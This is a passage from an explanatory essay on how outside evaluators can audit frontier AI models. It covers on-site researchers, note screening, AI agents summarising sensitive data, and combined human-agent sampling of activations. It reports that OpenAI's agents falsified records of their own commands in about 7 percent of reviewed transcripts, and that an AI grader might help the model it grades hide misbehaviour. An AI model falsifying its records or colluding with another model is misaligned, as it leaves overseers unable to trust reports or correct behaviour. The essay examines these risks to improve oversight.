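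These examples are good evidence that outsiders can find problems on site, but they concerned monitoring systems and transcripts. Evidence about activations may come from agreements that OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November 2026. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will place researchers at OpenAI to analyse model internals. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

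Providers worry that on-site readers will pick up secrets by accident, such as by overhearing a conversation. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising the readers, screening their notes before they leave, and making them wait before they can work for a competitor. Screening notes is also an output check, but a person's conclusions are harder to judge than a table of accuracies.

An AI agent would avoid some of these problems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly. In the hidden-motive experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an agent reached a correct conclusion from descriptions of activations, though this was an artificial case with a known answer.

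The Hugging Face investigation was a more realistic test, with less encouraging results. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyze, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Charnock and colleagues say these agents were often unreliable. The transcripts could also mislead them, because OpenAI's agents had learned to falsify the record of their own commands, which affected about 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed. Charnock and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI grader might help the model it is grading hide misbehaviour. This is a particular concern if the provider uses the same model, or a closely related one, as the reader.

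An agent and a person together would be easier to trust than an agent alone. Charnock and colleagues describe monitoring in which AI graders read many transcripts to produce aggregate figures, and people inspect a smaller sample. For activations, an agent could classify every case inside the provider's system, and an on-site researcher could classify a random sample of 100 without seeing the agent's answers. If the two agreed on 95, the agreement rate across all cases would probably be between 89% and 98%. The provider could release this estimate and the agent's totals without releasing any of the cases.
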